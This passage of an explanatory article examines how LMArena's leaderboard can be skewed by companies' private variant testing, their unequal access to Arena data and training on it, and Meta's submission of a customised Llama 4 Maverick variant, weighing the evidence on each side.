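Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can hide the lower rating benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model got 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in what voters liked.

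To stop selective reporting, Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every tested model's score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

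### Training on the leaderboard's own data

Testing on Arena also gives companies data, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

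LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also disputed the paper's claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately from models with downloadable weights. Its shares for the two add up to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In the traffic Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

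To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
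|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show for certain how people would vote on the live site. That is true, although the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings.

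The MMLU results are weak evidence of overfitting. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%. If overfitting had grown with the share of Arena data, the second drop should have been larger. MMLU also can't show whether the model got better at conversation, because it tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions. The Arena data may have made the model a better chatbot in general, or better only at the kinds of prompts and answers that are common on Arena. A chat test with prompts from another source could show which.

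### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog. The experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

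| | Submitted variant | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Name on Arena | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Style | Long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji | Less expressive, without the many emoji |
| Arena rank | 2nd | 32nd |

The rank of 32nd comes from a user's post included in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article also reports that the released model ranked below several older rivals, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

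LMArena published more than 2,000 of the submitted variant's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the variant's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies.

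Both the announcement and the model's name on Arena included the word "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But readers couldn't tell from either label that the rating belonged to a model they couldn't download.

Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places between the submitted variant and the released model. Arena's voters preferred the variant's answers, so its rating was a fair measure of how often it won votes, but it was a mistake to treat that rating as evidence about the released model.

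The released model ranked higher on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists it as 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. The two lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but the index suggests that the model was reasonably capable.

It is still unknown how much of the variant's advantage came from style. Its answers may also have been more helpful, and the two models could have differed in ways other than length, formatting and emoji. Finding out would require running both models on the same prompts, checking their answers for accuracy, and having people compare versions rewritten in the same style.
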